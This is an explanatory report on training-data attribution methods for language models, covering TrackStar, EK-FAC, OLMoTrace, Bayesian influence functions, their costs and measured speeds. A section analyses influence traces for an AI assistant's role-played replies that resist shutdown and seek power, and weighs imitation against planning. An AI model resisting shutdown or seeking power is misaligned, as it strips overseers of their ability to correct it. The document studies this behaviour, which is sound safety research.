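An ordinary influence score estimates how much a document affects the model's prediction on the query. After the rescaling in step 5, a TrackStar score measures only how closely the direction of the document's gradient matches the direction of the query's gradient. Chang and colleagues found the rescaling necessary because long passages have large gradients, and without it, long, irrelevant passages often ranked highest.

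At 4 bytes per number, a compressed gradient takes 262 kilobytes, so storing one for each of a billion documents takes 262 terabytes. This size per document is consistent with the 87 terabytes that Chang and colleagues report for C4, if they count in binary terabytes, which are about 10% larger. The 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo-2-32B would take about 840 terabytes. Uncompressed gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model would take 32 gigabytes per document, or 32 million terabytes for a billion documents.

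Once the index is built, a new query requires one gradient and a billion short dot products. The GPU from the earlier example could do that arithmetic in under a second, but reading the 262-terabyte index from disk at 10 gigabytes per second would take over seven hours. An auditor would therefore still process queries in groups or use an approximate index that requires reading only part of the data.

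TrackStar loses detail by reducing 8 billion numbers to 65,536. For the 8-billion-parameter model, results were still improving at that size when Chang and colleagues ran out of memory. They point out that factual questions may be especially demanding because facts about many different people and places are hard to compress.

They also found that a method can work on a small set of candidates and fail on a large one. They tested TRAK, an earlier method that also uses compressed gradients, on finding sentences that state a given fact. Each query scored 1 divided by the rank of the first result that states the fact, and the average over queries is called the mean reciprocal rank. TRAK's was 0.401 with about 300 candidate sentences per fact and 0.001 with 19.6 million.

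### Gradient search against word search

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar mainly on 5,415 factual prompts, such as one asking which country a college is in. For each prompt, they searched C4 with TrackStar, with BM25 and with Gecko, a model that turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings are close together. They checked whether the results stated the fact. They also trained the model being traced for one more step on each of the top ten results separately and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

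| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

TrackStar's passages affect the model's prediction about two and a half times as much as BM25's, even though BM25 finds a supporting passage for far more of the facts. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those labeled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%. So a passage that states a fact is often not the most effective text for teaching the model to produce it.

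The comparison slightly favors TrackStar, because the test trains on a passage for one step and TrackStar ranks passages by the direction of such a step. The test also measures only the effect of adding text. A passage like the tram story would therefore do badly on both the score and the test.

Chang and colleagues suspect a related problem behind some of TrackStar's stranger results. When the model correctly answered that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage was an advertisement for a comics podcast. If the model learned a fact early in training, the passages that taught it may now have small, uninformative gradients, and a long or repetitive passage can score higher by chance. An auditor should therefore expect some irrelevant documents even at the top of a trace, and read more than the first few.

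### Methods that skip the document gradients

OLMoTrace, the exact-match search tool from Liu and colleagues, searches an index of the corpus instead of running the model. The index has twelve parts. For a corpus of this size, locating a string in each part takes about 40 binary-search steps, with two disk reads per step, so the tool makes about 960 reads per token of the reply. With disks that allow 80,000 reads per second, a 100-token reply takes about 1.2 seconds. The tool runs on a machine with 40 terabytes of disk space and no GPU. Because each step halves the remaining range, doubling the corpus adds only one step to each search.

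A small change in wording defeats exact-match search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing search method, because every new name interrupts the match and the remaining fragments occur in many unrelated files. If renaming variables can hide the source of copied code, exact-match search has little chance of finding the source of a theme.

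A second alternative is to train the model briefly on its own output and check which training documents it then predicts differently, as in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026). In the influence formula, when the query is the log-probability of a text, swapping the text and the document leaves the score unchanged because the curvature matrix is symmetric. The effect of the output on a document should therefore indicate the effect of the document on the output.

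Berdoz and colleagues train two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the output more probable and the other to make it less probable. They then rank documents by the absolute difference in loss between the two copies. This takes two forward passes per document, or 4 operations per parameter per token instead of the 6 needed to compute a gradient, and requires no gradient storage. But each query needs its own pair of models, so queries can't share a pass. For 25 queries, the method takes about 17 times as much compute as a batched gradient search. Because the ranking ignores the sign of the difference, a document that makes the output less likely can also rank as high as one that makes it more likely.

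They tested the method on small models trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text and 2 million tokens of literature. After one training step on the method's top ten documents for a Wikipedia query, the probability of the output changed by an average of 78% of its original value, compared with 57% for BM25. The change was 8.9% for TrackStar, about the same as the 8.8% for randomly chosen documents.

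That result is hard to reconcile with TrackStar's strong results on C4. Berdoz and colleagues used much smaller models, used whole generated sentences as queries rather than short answers, counted changes in either direction, and left the query statistics out of TrackStar's curvature correction. Any of these differences could have affected the result. They also retrained their literature model without the top documents for four outputs, and the loss rose most when they removed the documents their own method had chosen. Four outputs are too few to settle which method is better, and neither experiment shows how the new method would perform on billions of documents.

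Bayesian influence functions avoid both document gradients and the inverse Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, repeatedly nudge the trained parameters with random noise, while gradient steps on training batches and a pull toward the original values keep them in a region where the model still works well. At each of many such settings, they record the loss on every document and the value of the query. The score is the negative covariance between the two,

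$$\text{BIF}(z_m, f) = -\text{Cov}\big(L(z_m, \theta),\, f(\theta)\big),$$

so a document scores high if its loss tends to be low at the settings where the reply is more probable.

The two-parameter example shows why this accounts for curvature. Noise moves a parameter further where the loss is flat. If the variance of each parameter is 1 divided by its curvature, the steep parameter has a variance of 0.25 and the flat one has 4. Document A's loss falls by 2 for each unit of the steep parameter, so its score is $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$. Document B's loss falls by 0.5 for each unit of the flat parameter, so its score is $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. The inverse Hessian gave the same scores.

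The method works with any differentiable network, including the attention layers that Grosse and colleagues left out, and can compute the influence of every token on every other token at once. For Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, it linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". It also needs no compute-heavy fitting step, so Kreer and colleagues recommend it for small numbers of queries and fine-grained questions.

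The method takes far too much compute to run on a whole corpus. Each parameter setting requires a forward pass over every document, at 2 operations per parameter per token, so 300 settings would take a hundred times as much compute as one gradient pass. In slides for a conference talk, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the method's limits as models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, less than a thousandth of C4. They also list as an open question how to choose the method's own settings, which include the strength of the noise and of the pull toward the original parameters. These choices affect what the scores mean because they are part of the definition of the quantity being estimated.

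Of the methods that use the model, ranking documents by an internal feature takes the least compute. A researcher picks a direction in the model's activations, such as one of the concept directions that Kowal and colleagues used as queries, runs each document through the model, and records how strongly it activates that direction. Each document requires one forward pass, which can stop at the layer in question, and one stored number per feature. But a strong activation only shows that the trained model detects the concept in the document, not that the document contributed to the behavior. For example, a report condemning cruelty might strongly activate a cruelty feature without having made the model crueler. A document that taught the behavior indirectly might not activate the feature at all.

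### Libraries and measured speeds

In 2026 an auditor can use existing libraries instead of writing this software from scratch. Kronfluence is an open-source library for K-FAC and EK-FAC. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of the same name that adds TrackStar and several other methods. It can store gradients for later queries or score documents on the fly. Scoring on the fly needs little disk space but requires the queries in advance. A third library, dattri-LLM, can also collect gradients during an ordinary training run without changes to the training code.

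Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, compared the three libraries on four H200 GPUs with Qwen models. The table gives the number of 512-token sequences each library processed per second. A dash means the library ran out of memory.

| Library | Gradient dot product, 3B model | EK-FAC, 3B model | EK-FAC, 7B model | EK-FAC, 110B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | 186 | 116 | 83.9 | 5.6 |
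| Bergson | 43.2 | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| Kronfluence | 64.4 | 1 | – | – |

At 186 sequences per second, a billion documents of this length would take about 62 days on the four GPUs.

The gap in the EK-FAC columns overstates the difference between the programs. In this test, dattri-LLM compressed the gradients before fitting the curvature, while Bergson and Kronfluence fitted it at full size. Each run also scored only 512 sequences, so the time spent on the fit affects the result much more than it would in a search of a whole corpus. dattri-LLM was on average 3.8 times as fast as LogIX, a fourth library that uses the same compression. Quirke and colleagues also completed EK-FAC runs on 14-billion-parameter models with both Bergson and Kronfluence, on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

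Bergson also includes methods that need more computation than influence functions. MAGIC repeats the training run and follows the effect of each example through every later update. SOURCE approximates this using a few saved checkpoints. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and retrained it 400 times to see how well each method predicted the effects of changing the training data. The average rank correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar.

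They advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. For pretraining text, this leaves little choice, because MAGIC requires repeating the training run being studied, and SOURCE needs intermediate checkpoints, which many developers of open models don't publish. The methods that can be applied to a pretraining corpus predicted the results of retraining least well in this test, although it involved only one small fine-tuned model.

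### Combining methods

Because the methods fail in different ways, an auditor can use one that needs little compute to prepare for one that needs more. Exact-match search and BM25 can find literal matches within seconds. The auditor can then use a stored index of compressed gradients to search the whole corpus for documents that share few words with the query, and rescore the best 10,000 using EK-FAC without compression. Computing the gradients for that last step would take the GPU in the earlier example about nine minutes, assuming an 8-billion-parameter model and passages as long as those in C4. Filtering by gradients instead of shared words can keep thematic matches, but it still misses any document that the compressed index ranks too low.

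The table compares the methods. Costs in operations are per parameter and per token searched.

| Method | What it measures | Largest demonstrated scale | Cost | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC on a filtered or sampled corpus | Estimated effect of extra weight on a document | 52B model, a fraction of its corpus | 6 operations, shared by batched queries, plus the fit | Documents outside the filter or sample |
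| TrackStar | Similarity between compressed gradients | 8B model, 160B tokens | 6 operations once, then 262 kilobytes per document | Facts learned early; details lost in compression |
| BM25 | Shared words | 365 million passages in the C4 test | No model computation | Thematic matches |
| OLMoTrace | Verbatim overlap | 4.6 trillion tokens | About 5 seconds per reply, 40 terabytes of disk | Reworded text and thematic matches |
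| Bayesian influence functions | Covariance of document loss and query under noise | About 3B parameters, 50 million tokens | 2 operations for each noisy setting | Anything outside a small candidate set |
| Brief training on the output | Change in a document's loss | Small GPT-2-style model, 230 million tokens | 4 operations for every query | Whether a document helps or hinders the output |
| Feature activation | Presence of a chosen concept in a document | – | At most 2 operations | Documents that teach a behavior without expressing the concept |
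| MAGIC | Effect of an example through the whole training run | 7B model, fine-tuned on 130 million tokens | More than repeating the training run | Pretraining text, unless the auditor can repeat pretraining |

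## What the documents behind role-play and shutdown answers look like

Someone has to read an auditor's trace to work out how the documents in it relate to the behavior. The claim that abstract behavior draws on documents with related themes comes from 2023 experiments in which Grosse and colleagues read the lists of documents traced for an AI assistant's answers about its goals and its own shutdown.

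### Models, queries and candidates

Grosse and colleagues computed influence on four pretrained models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their queries included simple facts, famous quotations, translations, math word problems and code with meaningless variable names. Other queries came from conversations with the early Anthropic assistant, which sometimes played a misaligned AI.

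The candidate documents were 512-token excerpts from the pretraining text. Some results come from the word-filtered sets of 10,000 excerpts, but most come from an unfiltered sample of at least 10 million. That sample is about 5.1 billion tokens, roughly 0.1% of the amount of data used to train OLMo-2-32B. The researchers had estimated that, for most queries, scanning 5 million excerpts would turn up ten that score at least as high as the top ten in the word-filtered set.

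Grosse and colleagues also left out excerpts whose influence came almost entirely from one or two tokens, because these usually looked irrelevant. If $a$ is the list of token contributions, they excluded an excerpt when $\lVert a\rVert_2 / \lVert a\rVert_1$ was above 2/3. Influence spread evenly over 512 tokens gives a ratio of 0.04, three equal tokens give 0.58, and two give 0.71. They don't know whether the excluded excerpts reflect errors in the method or real influence. The rule may make the lists look more thematic than they are, since a match on a short phrase concentrates influence on a few tokens. But they applied the rule to both small and large models, so it can't easily explain a difference between them.

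### The shutdown reply

For the 810-million-parameter model, the top twenty excerpts all share short phrases with the assistant's reply but have little or nothing to do with its meaning. The reply contains "continue existing" and "as long as possible". The excerpts include a news report about an Israeli government that had no right to "continue existing", advice on which jobs will survive automation, and spam comments about cannabis oil.

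The top excerpt for the 52-billion-parameter model comes from a novel in which a crew is about to leave the computer Hal behind on a spaceship. The second comes from a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Grosse and colleagues present these two alongside the dialogue among a sick person's body parts from the word-filtered search, and see in all three a desire to carry on when facing a farewell or death.

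That description is somewhat generous. They write that Hal pleads with the crew to stay, but in the printed passage Hal only says it is sorry they can't and asks why. In the illness dialogue, the character Depression asks whether they could "just stop breathing".

The full top ten for the large model is also more mixed than these examples. Four excerpts involve artificial minds: the Hal passage, a list of stock replies for a chatbot asked about its feelings, a story about a household AI that locks its owner in for his own good, and an online exchange with a machine from space. Two more, the desert story and a scene in which aliens decide whether humanity may live, are about survival. One is a legal argument about consent to organ donation. The other three, a dialogue among geometric shapes, a commentary on jihadism and a dispute over a truck sale, have no obvious thematic link to the reply.

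Some of these texts also share phrases with the reply. Hal's first line begins with "I enjoy", the aliens discuss whether to let humanity "continue existing", and the organ donation text contains "do not consent". The jihadism commentary quotes the phrase "dependence on the continuation of", while the assistant said its existence "depends on the continuation of" the experiment. Such overlaps could be accidental in excerpts this long, but the last one is the most plausible explanation for an otherwise puzzling result. The large model's trace seems to contain both thematic and literal matches, while the small model's contains almost only literal ones.

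### The same change in other queries

In the paperclips query, a user asks for a plan to make many paperclips and tells the assistant to think like a "superintelligent goal-directed agent". The assistant's plan includes defending its factory against attempts to shut down production. The scenario follows a well-known thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The small model's top excerpt is mostly the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. The large model's top five include an essay on a computer game based on the thought experiment and a text explaining why an AI with almost any goal would try to gain power.

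The table gives one excerpt per model for this and five other queries. On Grosse and colleagues' scale, a score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the excerpt would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7.

| Query | 810M model | Score | 52B model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for making paperclips | The word "paper", repeated | 0.910 | Speculation about self-aware machines hiding their abilities | 0.075 |
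| Assistant says it wants power and survival | Tips for hacking a Minecraft server | 0.229 | Essay on machines that would disable their off switch | 0.088 |
| Assistant rejects trading harmlessness for helpfulness | Comment on parody, with the phrase "race to the bottom" | 0.681 | Article on designing safe goals for AI agents | 0.126 |
| Joke answer naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Post about the band Nickelback, also named in the answer | 2.570 | Political satire about Brexit | 0.096 |
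| Word problem about selling hair clips | Legal text about clips on an elevator | 0.411 | Worked example that counts friends | 0.081 |
| Binary search code with variables named A, B, C | Text repeating those letters | 0.149 | The same kind of search in Java, with ordinary names | 0.015 |

The large model's excerpt for paperclips ranked fourth, the one for the word problem second, and the one for the code third. Grosse and colleagues say they picked these excerpts as illustrations. The large and small models' excerpts don't show the same contrast for simple facts, because even the small model's excerpts often contain the information needed to complete the sentence.

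In every row, the more abstract match has the lower score. The large model seems to depend less on any one text, which makes its behavior harder to trace to particular documents.

The best evidence for abstraction comes from other languages, where shared phrases can explain little of the influence. Grosse and colleagues took the ten top English excerpts for the shutdown query and for a factual query about water, translated both queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same excerpts against the translations. In the 810-million-parameter model, the excerpts had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence rose with each increase in model size. The test covers only two queries, but it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a text has the right theme.

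They also checked that their method could find copying. For six queries that quote famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address, the top 100 excerpts all contained near-identical text. They found no clear match like this for the assistant's ordinary answers. The assistant therefore probably didn't copy the shutdown reply from one source, especially since the word filter favors excerpts that repeat the reply's wording.

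### How concentrated the influence is

A few excerpts have far more influence than the rest. Grosse and colleagues fitted curves to the top 500 scores from a scan of 5 million excerpts, and for most queries a power law fitted best. In a power law, the density of scores falls as

$$p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

above some cutoff. For the shutdown query $\alpha$ was 2.28, so the number of excerpts scoring above $x$ falls as $x^{-1.28}$, and an excerpt with ten times the influence is only about 19 times as rare. (Their printed formula for the cumulative distribution uses $\alpha$ where this one has $\alpha - 1$, but only the version here agrees with their statement that the standard deviation is infinite.) A test of fit rejected the power law for two of eight queries. Shutdown was not one of them.

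On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of excerpts held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Anthropic's summary says that a small fraction of the training data makes up most of the influence, which is true of the top 1% only at the upper end of that range. The measure is crude because, if many excerpts raise or lower the probability more or less at random, counting only the increases exaggerates those excerpts' share and understates the importance of the top ones.

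Even so, no single excerpt accounts for a reply. In the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted, influence scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. A score of 0.1 means that an extra copy of the text in the training data would make the reply about 11% more probable, a tiny effect given how much information several sentences contain. They conclude that the model learned these replies from many texts together.

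This conclusion is safer for the sample than for the whole corpus. With a power-law exponent of 1.28, the highest score in a random sample grows roughly as the sample size to the power 0.78. If the corpus were 100 times the size of the scan and the power law held throughout, its top score would typically be more than 30 times the highest one found. The power law may well break down before scores get that high, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a partial search has found the most influential document.

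### Which layers carry the influence

EK-FAC splits each influence score by layer, so Grosse and colleagues could check where in the network the influence lies. They averaged over 25,000 excerpts, the top 500 for each of 50 queries, and found that influence was spread almost evenly across the layers of the 52-billion-parameter model. But for memorized quotations and simple facts it was concentrated in the upper layers, near the output, and for math, code and translation in the middle layers. Influence on role-play queries was also mainly in the middle layers, with some at both ends of the network.

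They then reranked the top 10,000 excerpts using only a third of the layers at a time. For the answer in which the assistant says it wants to "survive and thrive", a business text about learning organizations ranked first with the upper third, because it contains that phrase. An article about fake video that uses the word "superintelligent" ranked first with the lower third, and the essay about machines that would disable their off switch ranked first with the middle third.

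The same model and query can therefore give literal or thematic matches, depending on which layers a researcher includes. Many earlier studies scored only the final layer to save computation and, on this evidence, would tend to miss thematic matches.

### Why word order matters

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the top excerpts for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" always mentioned the office before the name. To test this, they wrote sentences about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored each one as if it were a training document. In the query, the model had to produce the name.

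Rewording the sentence hardly affected its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence fell sharply. Deleting the rest of that sentence made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. A test with an invented chemical substance gave the same result.

The effect also appears in translation. An excerpt with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 for an English-to-Mandarin query. When the order within each pair was reversed, the excerpt scored 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

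This is a problem for a simple account in which large models store what a text means and use that meaning wherever it applies. On that account, the two sentences about Zorald Pfaff should have similar influence because they state the same fact. But the model, which could generalize across different wordings, failed to do so when the order of the fact's parts was reversed.

Grosse and colleagues suggest a mechanism in which a network's lower layers begin processing the words it has already read, and its upper layers work out the next word. If a training sentence starts with the name, training changes how the lower layers represent the name as input. Answering the query requires the upper layers to produce the name as output, and those layers have different parameters.

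They caution that a full training run might still teach a model to connect the two directions in ways that these local estimates miss. But if the effect does carry over to behavior, a topic search would overestimate implicit coverage. A corpus could contain many texts that describe a machine accepting shutdown before mentioning the request, and these might do little to make a model accept shutdown when someone asks for it.

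The study therefore contains evidence for two claims that sound contradictory. The large model's traces and the translated queries are evidence of abstraction, while the small model's traces, the outer layers and the word-order tests are evidence that influence follows surface form. These results are compatible because they concern different models, layers and kinds of change to a text, but a citation that omits those conditions is misleading. The complaint by Kowal and colleagues that single-example queries favor surface resemblance fits the evidence for surface form.

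### Imitation or planning

Grosse and colleagues infer from the role-play traces that the assistant was imitating examples and descriptions of how certain kinds of agents behave. Safety researchers worry about another explanation, that it was planning, for instance by working out that it could not reach its goals if someone shut it down. The table lists what a trace should contain in each case.

| Explanation | Expected in the trace | What they found |
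|---|---|---|
| Copying | Near-identical sentences | None |
| Imitation | Stories and essays about AIs that behave this way | Many, along with unrelated texts |
| Planning learned from particular texts | Texts that work through complex plans | None |
| Planning learned from a very large number of texts | No planning text high enough to notice | Consistent with the result |

The trace is good evidence against copying. It is much weaker evidence against planning, because a general skill might draw a little on millions of texts, none of which would rank at the top. Stories about machines could then lead the list because they share a topic with the reply. If a list led by such stories is 90% likely when the model imitates and 60% likely when it plans using a general skill, someone who began with even odds should raise the probability of imitation only to 60%.

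Grosse and colleagues accept most of this. They call their evidence against planning weak, and argue that imitation is the simpler explanation and accounts for what they saw. They also considered detailed planning implausible given what models could do in 2023, an assumption that would need new justification for later models.

The essay about off switches, one of the top excerpts, argues that a machine sent to fetch coffee will want to stay on, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. A model could learn from this text that AIs in essays resist shutdown and play that part, or it could learn the argument and apply it to itself. The essay would be influential in both cases, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

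A better test would have the user explain that shutting down is the only way for the assistant to achieve its stated goal. A model that plans toward that goal should agree to shut down, while one that imitates reluctant robots might still refuse. Even clear evidence of imitation would be only partly reassuring, because a model with access to real tools could do harm while playing a character.

### Reading themes into a list

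People are good at finding connections and survival is a broad theme, so a reader who knows the query might find some link to it in almost any story. By the generous count above, seven of the ten shutdown excerpts for the large model have a thematic link to the reply. The significance of that count depends on how often a reader would see such a link in a random excerpt. If readers saw one in a tenth of random excerpts, a list of ten would have seven or more links by chance about once in 110,000 lists. If they saw one in half of them, the chance would be 17%.

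To partly address this, Grosse and colleagues hired crowdworkers through Surge AI to summarize the top excerpts for seven queries and describe how each excerpt related to its query. The workers found a majority of the excerpts relevant.

But the workers read in the instructions that the excerpts may have influenced the chatbot and that some connections "might be subtle", which encourages people to look for a link. They also received only top-ranked excerpts, with no random ones for comparison, so we can't tell from their answers how often they would have found a link by chance.

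The workers did judge some texts irrelevant, however. One query asks where a bullet goes without gravity or air resistance. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the workers connected most of the excerpts to physics or to bullets, though their only link for a text about photography was that photographers also take "shots". For a smaller model, they said that an article about Bitcoin and a text about a rowing machine didn't seem relevant. Since the workers could reject a text, their summaries support the claim that larger models' traces are more thematic, but they don't show how much of the theme in any one trace is real.

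A stricter study would mix the top excerpts with random ones and with top excerpts from other queries, then have readers match each excerpt to a query without knowing how it was chosen. It could also include the top BM25 results, to check whether tracing finds themes that a keyword search misses.

### Limits and later work on open models

Grosse and colleagues left out the attention layers, so they may have missed some patterns of influence. To save memory, they simplified the curvature matrices further for the 52-billion-parameter model. In a test on the smallest model, this simplification slightly lowered the agreement with full EK-FAC.

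A more serious limit is that the assistant is larger than the traced models and has been fine-tuned. Traces change so much with model size that it is unclear how far the conclusions apply to the assistant. Fine-tuning also adds error to influence estimates.

*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to fine-tuned models, tracing their output back to pretraining text. Its largest test uses dolly-v2-3b, a 3-billion-parameter model whose pretraining and fine-tuning data are both public. The method fits one set of EK-FAC factors to the pretrained model and another to the fine-tuned one. For a case study on stereotyped output, the pretraining factors came from about 0.33% of The Pile, the model's pretraining corpus.

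This makes it possible to ask which pretraining texts influenced a fine-tuned model's answer. However, the case studies on dolly-v2-3b concern factual knowledge and social bias, so they don't replicate the findings on role-play. Studying a single model also can't show whether traces become more thematic as models get larger. A replication would need several open models of different sizes trained on the same public corpus. The largest might have to be well above 3 billion parameters, because Grosse and colleagues found sensible traces for some of the more sophisticated behaviors only in their largest models.

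## Reasoning and grammar learned from indirect evidence

The shutdown traces are hard to judge partly because nobody knows in advance which texts should teach a model to play a robot that is reluctant to be shut down. Mathematics and grammar are easier to study because a reader can check whether a document contains the answer to a problem or an example of a grammatical construction, and so whether the model could have copied it.

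Linguists call a sentence direct evidence for a pattern if it contains the pattern, and indirect evidence if it doesn't but still helps a learner infer it. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the invented word "wug". Someone who hears "wug helped his friend" can work out that "wug loves himself" is correct and "wug loves herself" is not, without having heard either sentence. In arithmetic, a page stating that 7 − 4 = 3 is direct evidence for that subtraction, and a worksheet that subtracts other numbers is indirect evidence.

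### Searching for the answers to math problems

Some researchers suspect that a language model solves math problems by retrieving the answer to each step from memory and patching the steps together. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using the 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R. In a blog post with Mozes and colleagues, Laura Ruis recalls that she expected to find retrieval and was surprised by the result.

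Both models had the same training data. The researchers took six documents at random from every training batch, for a total of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens. They then used EK-FAC to score every document against 100 queries per model: 40 factual questions, 40 math problems and 20 control questions that look similar but need neither recall nor reasoning.

The math problems came from tasks that the model got right at least 80% of the time. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. Both also calculated the slope of a line. Each query was the model's whole completion, including its step-by-step working.

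The researchers searched for the answer in the top 500 documents of each trace, which are the top 0.01% of the sample. They used keywords and a larger Cohere model to find candidates, then checked them by hand. For math problems, they also counted an answer as found if the steps appeared in separate documents.

| Queries with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
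| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Math problems | 7.4% | 0% |

According to the blog post, the percentages cover only the questions the model answered correctly, so 55% is 11 questions out of 20 and 30% is 6 out of 20. The difference between the models means little, because only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same and the larger model's questions were more obscure.

The 7.4% is only two problems, and at least one of them is a doubtful case of retrieval. A worksheet on the order of operations contains 5 − 3 = 2, a step in one of the problems, and ranked second for that problem. But the worksheet was also in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic problems, so most of its influence probably has nothing to do with that subtraction.

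The answers might also be missing from the top of the traces because the sample doesn't contain them. Ruis and colleagues could largely rule this out for arithmetic. For 13 of the 20 problems, they found documents outside the top 500 that answer at least one step. For one problem, the sample contained every step, in documents that ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million. By the method's estimate, a document ranked as low as the second of these makes the model's answer less probable.

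There is much less evidence for the 35B model. The search found only seven documents with the answer to any step of its problems, and four of those were in the top 0.02%. The 35B model's traces may contain few answers partly because there were few to find.

### What procedural knowledge means for one slope problem

One of the problems asks for the slope of the line through the points (94, 62) and (95, 19). The solution has three steps.

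1. Subtract the vertical coordinates: 19 − 62 = −43.
2. Subtract the horizontal coordinates: 95 − 94 = 1.
3. Divide the first result by the second: −43 / 1 = −43.

There are about 100 million problems that involve finding the slope between two points with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 100, so the corpus is unlikely to contain any particular one. But these problems use only about 10,000 different subtractions, and a web-scale corpus could easily contain all of them. A model could therefore solve a slope problem missing from the corpus by retrieving every step.

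Procedural knowledge is a method that works for any numbers, in this case the formula

$$m = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1}.$$

One highly influential document was a JavaScript function that checks for a vertical line and then computes this fraction. Another was a multiple-choice question with the formula as its correct answer. Neither contains −43, but training on either could make the model more likely to write out the fraction and substitute the numbers from the problem. They would also help with finding the slope of the line through (90, 20) and (94, 64), which is 44/4 = 11.

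Ruis and colleagues found 20 documents of this kind by hand, seven with code and thirteen with equations. At least one was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. Many of the other top documents contain similar arithmetic on other numbers. That description is based on labels assigned by the larger Cohere model, which were not very reliable. The researchers had to discard the label for step-by-step reasoning because the model applied it to almost every document.

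### One document, many problems

The main evidence for procedural knowledge is a correlation test. Each query has a list of 5 million influence scores, one per document. The correlation between two queries' lists is close to 1 if the same documents help and hinder both answers, and close to 0 if the lists are unrelated. If the model retrieved its answers, it would depend on different documents for problems with different numbers, so the correlations should be low. If it had learned a procedure, the correlations should be high for problems of the same type, even when the numbers differ.

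For the two slope problems above, the correlation in the 35B model was 0.89. Pairs of slope problems had an average correlation of 0.32 in the 7B model. Pairs of factual questions averaged only 0.06 in the 7B model and 0.03 in the 35B model, and problems of different types generally didn't correlate either.

However, the larger model's answers to those two slope problems have the same wording apart from the numbers. The query is the log-probability of the whole answer, so any document that makes "Slope = (change in y) / (change in x)" more likely would help with both. Layout also matters, since two slope problems with the same solution, −22, correlated at only 0.55 when one answer had fewer line breaks. Two control questions, which state how many children are in a bus or marbles in a jar and then ask for that number, correlated at 0.38 although they need no reasoning.

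To allow for this, Ruis and colleagues found the highest correlation between each type of problem and any unrelated query. They then counted how many pairs of problems of that type had a higher correlation.

| Task | Model | Pairs above the threshold, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | 84 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 |

They conclude that superficial similarities mostly explain the correlations for linear equations. The case for procedural knowledge therefore depends mainly on slopes, and less on arithmetic. Even for slopes, the threshold doesn't fully separate procedure from wording, because the unrelated queries don't share the slope answers' stock sentences. A better control would keep those sentences and change the formula.

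The numbers themselves seem to have had little effect on the correlations. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the attention layers may determine the numbers, but their calculation, like that of Grosse and colleagues, treated attention as fixed. If they are right, the traces could explain how the model learned to set out a slope calculation but not how it gets the numbers right.

### Influence per document and the role of code

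The researchers also compared how much the models depend on individual documents. A long answer contains more information than a short one, so they divided each influence score by the information in the answer, measured in nats. An answer with probability $p$ contains $-\ln p$ nats, so one with a probability of 1% contains about 4.6.

By this measure, the top documents usually had less influence on answers to math problems than on answers to factual questions, and their influence varied less from one problem to the next. Ruis and colleagues infer that the model relies on a few specific documents for a fact, which a random sample may miss, and on a more general pool of text for a calculation.

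One of their results fits this account less well. In the 35B model, the top-ranked documents held a larger share of the total positive influence for math than for facts, but the share should be smaller if reasoning draws a little from many documents. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over many repetitions. They also say the result could be noise, since the top document for the math problem with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to it.

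Code is prominent in the math traces. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, was 50 times as common in the smaller model's top 50 documents as in the training data, and 62 times as common in the larger model's. Other code was about twice as common as expected.

This is weaker evidence that code teaches reasoning than it first appears, because code was also overrepresented at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that make the answers less probable, and near the top for control questions that need no reasoning. Code clearly affects how the models write step-by-step answers, but it is still unknown which kinds of code help and which hinder.

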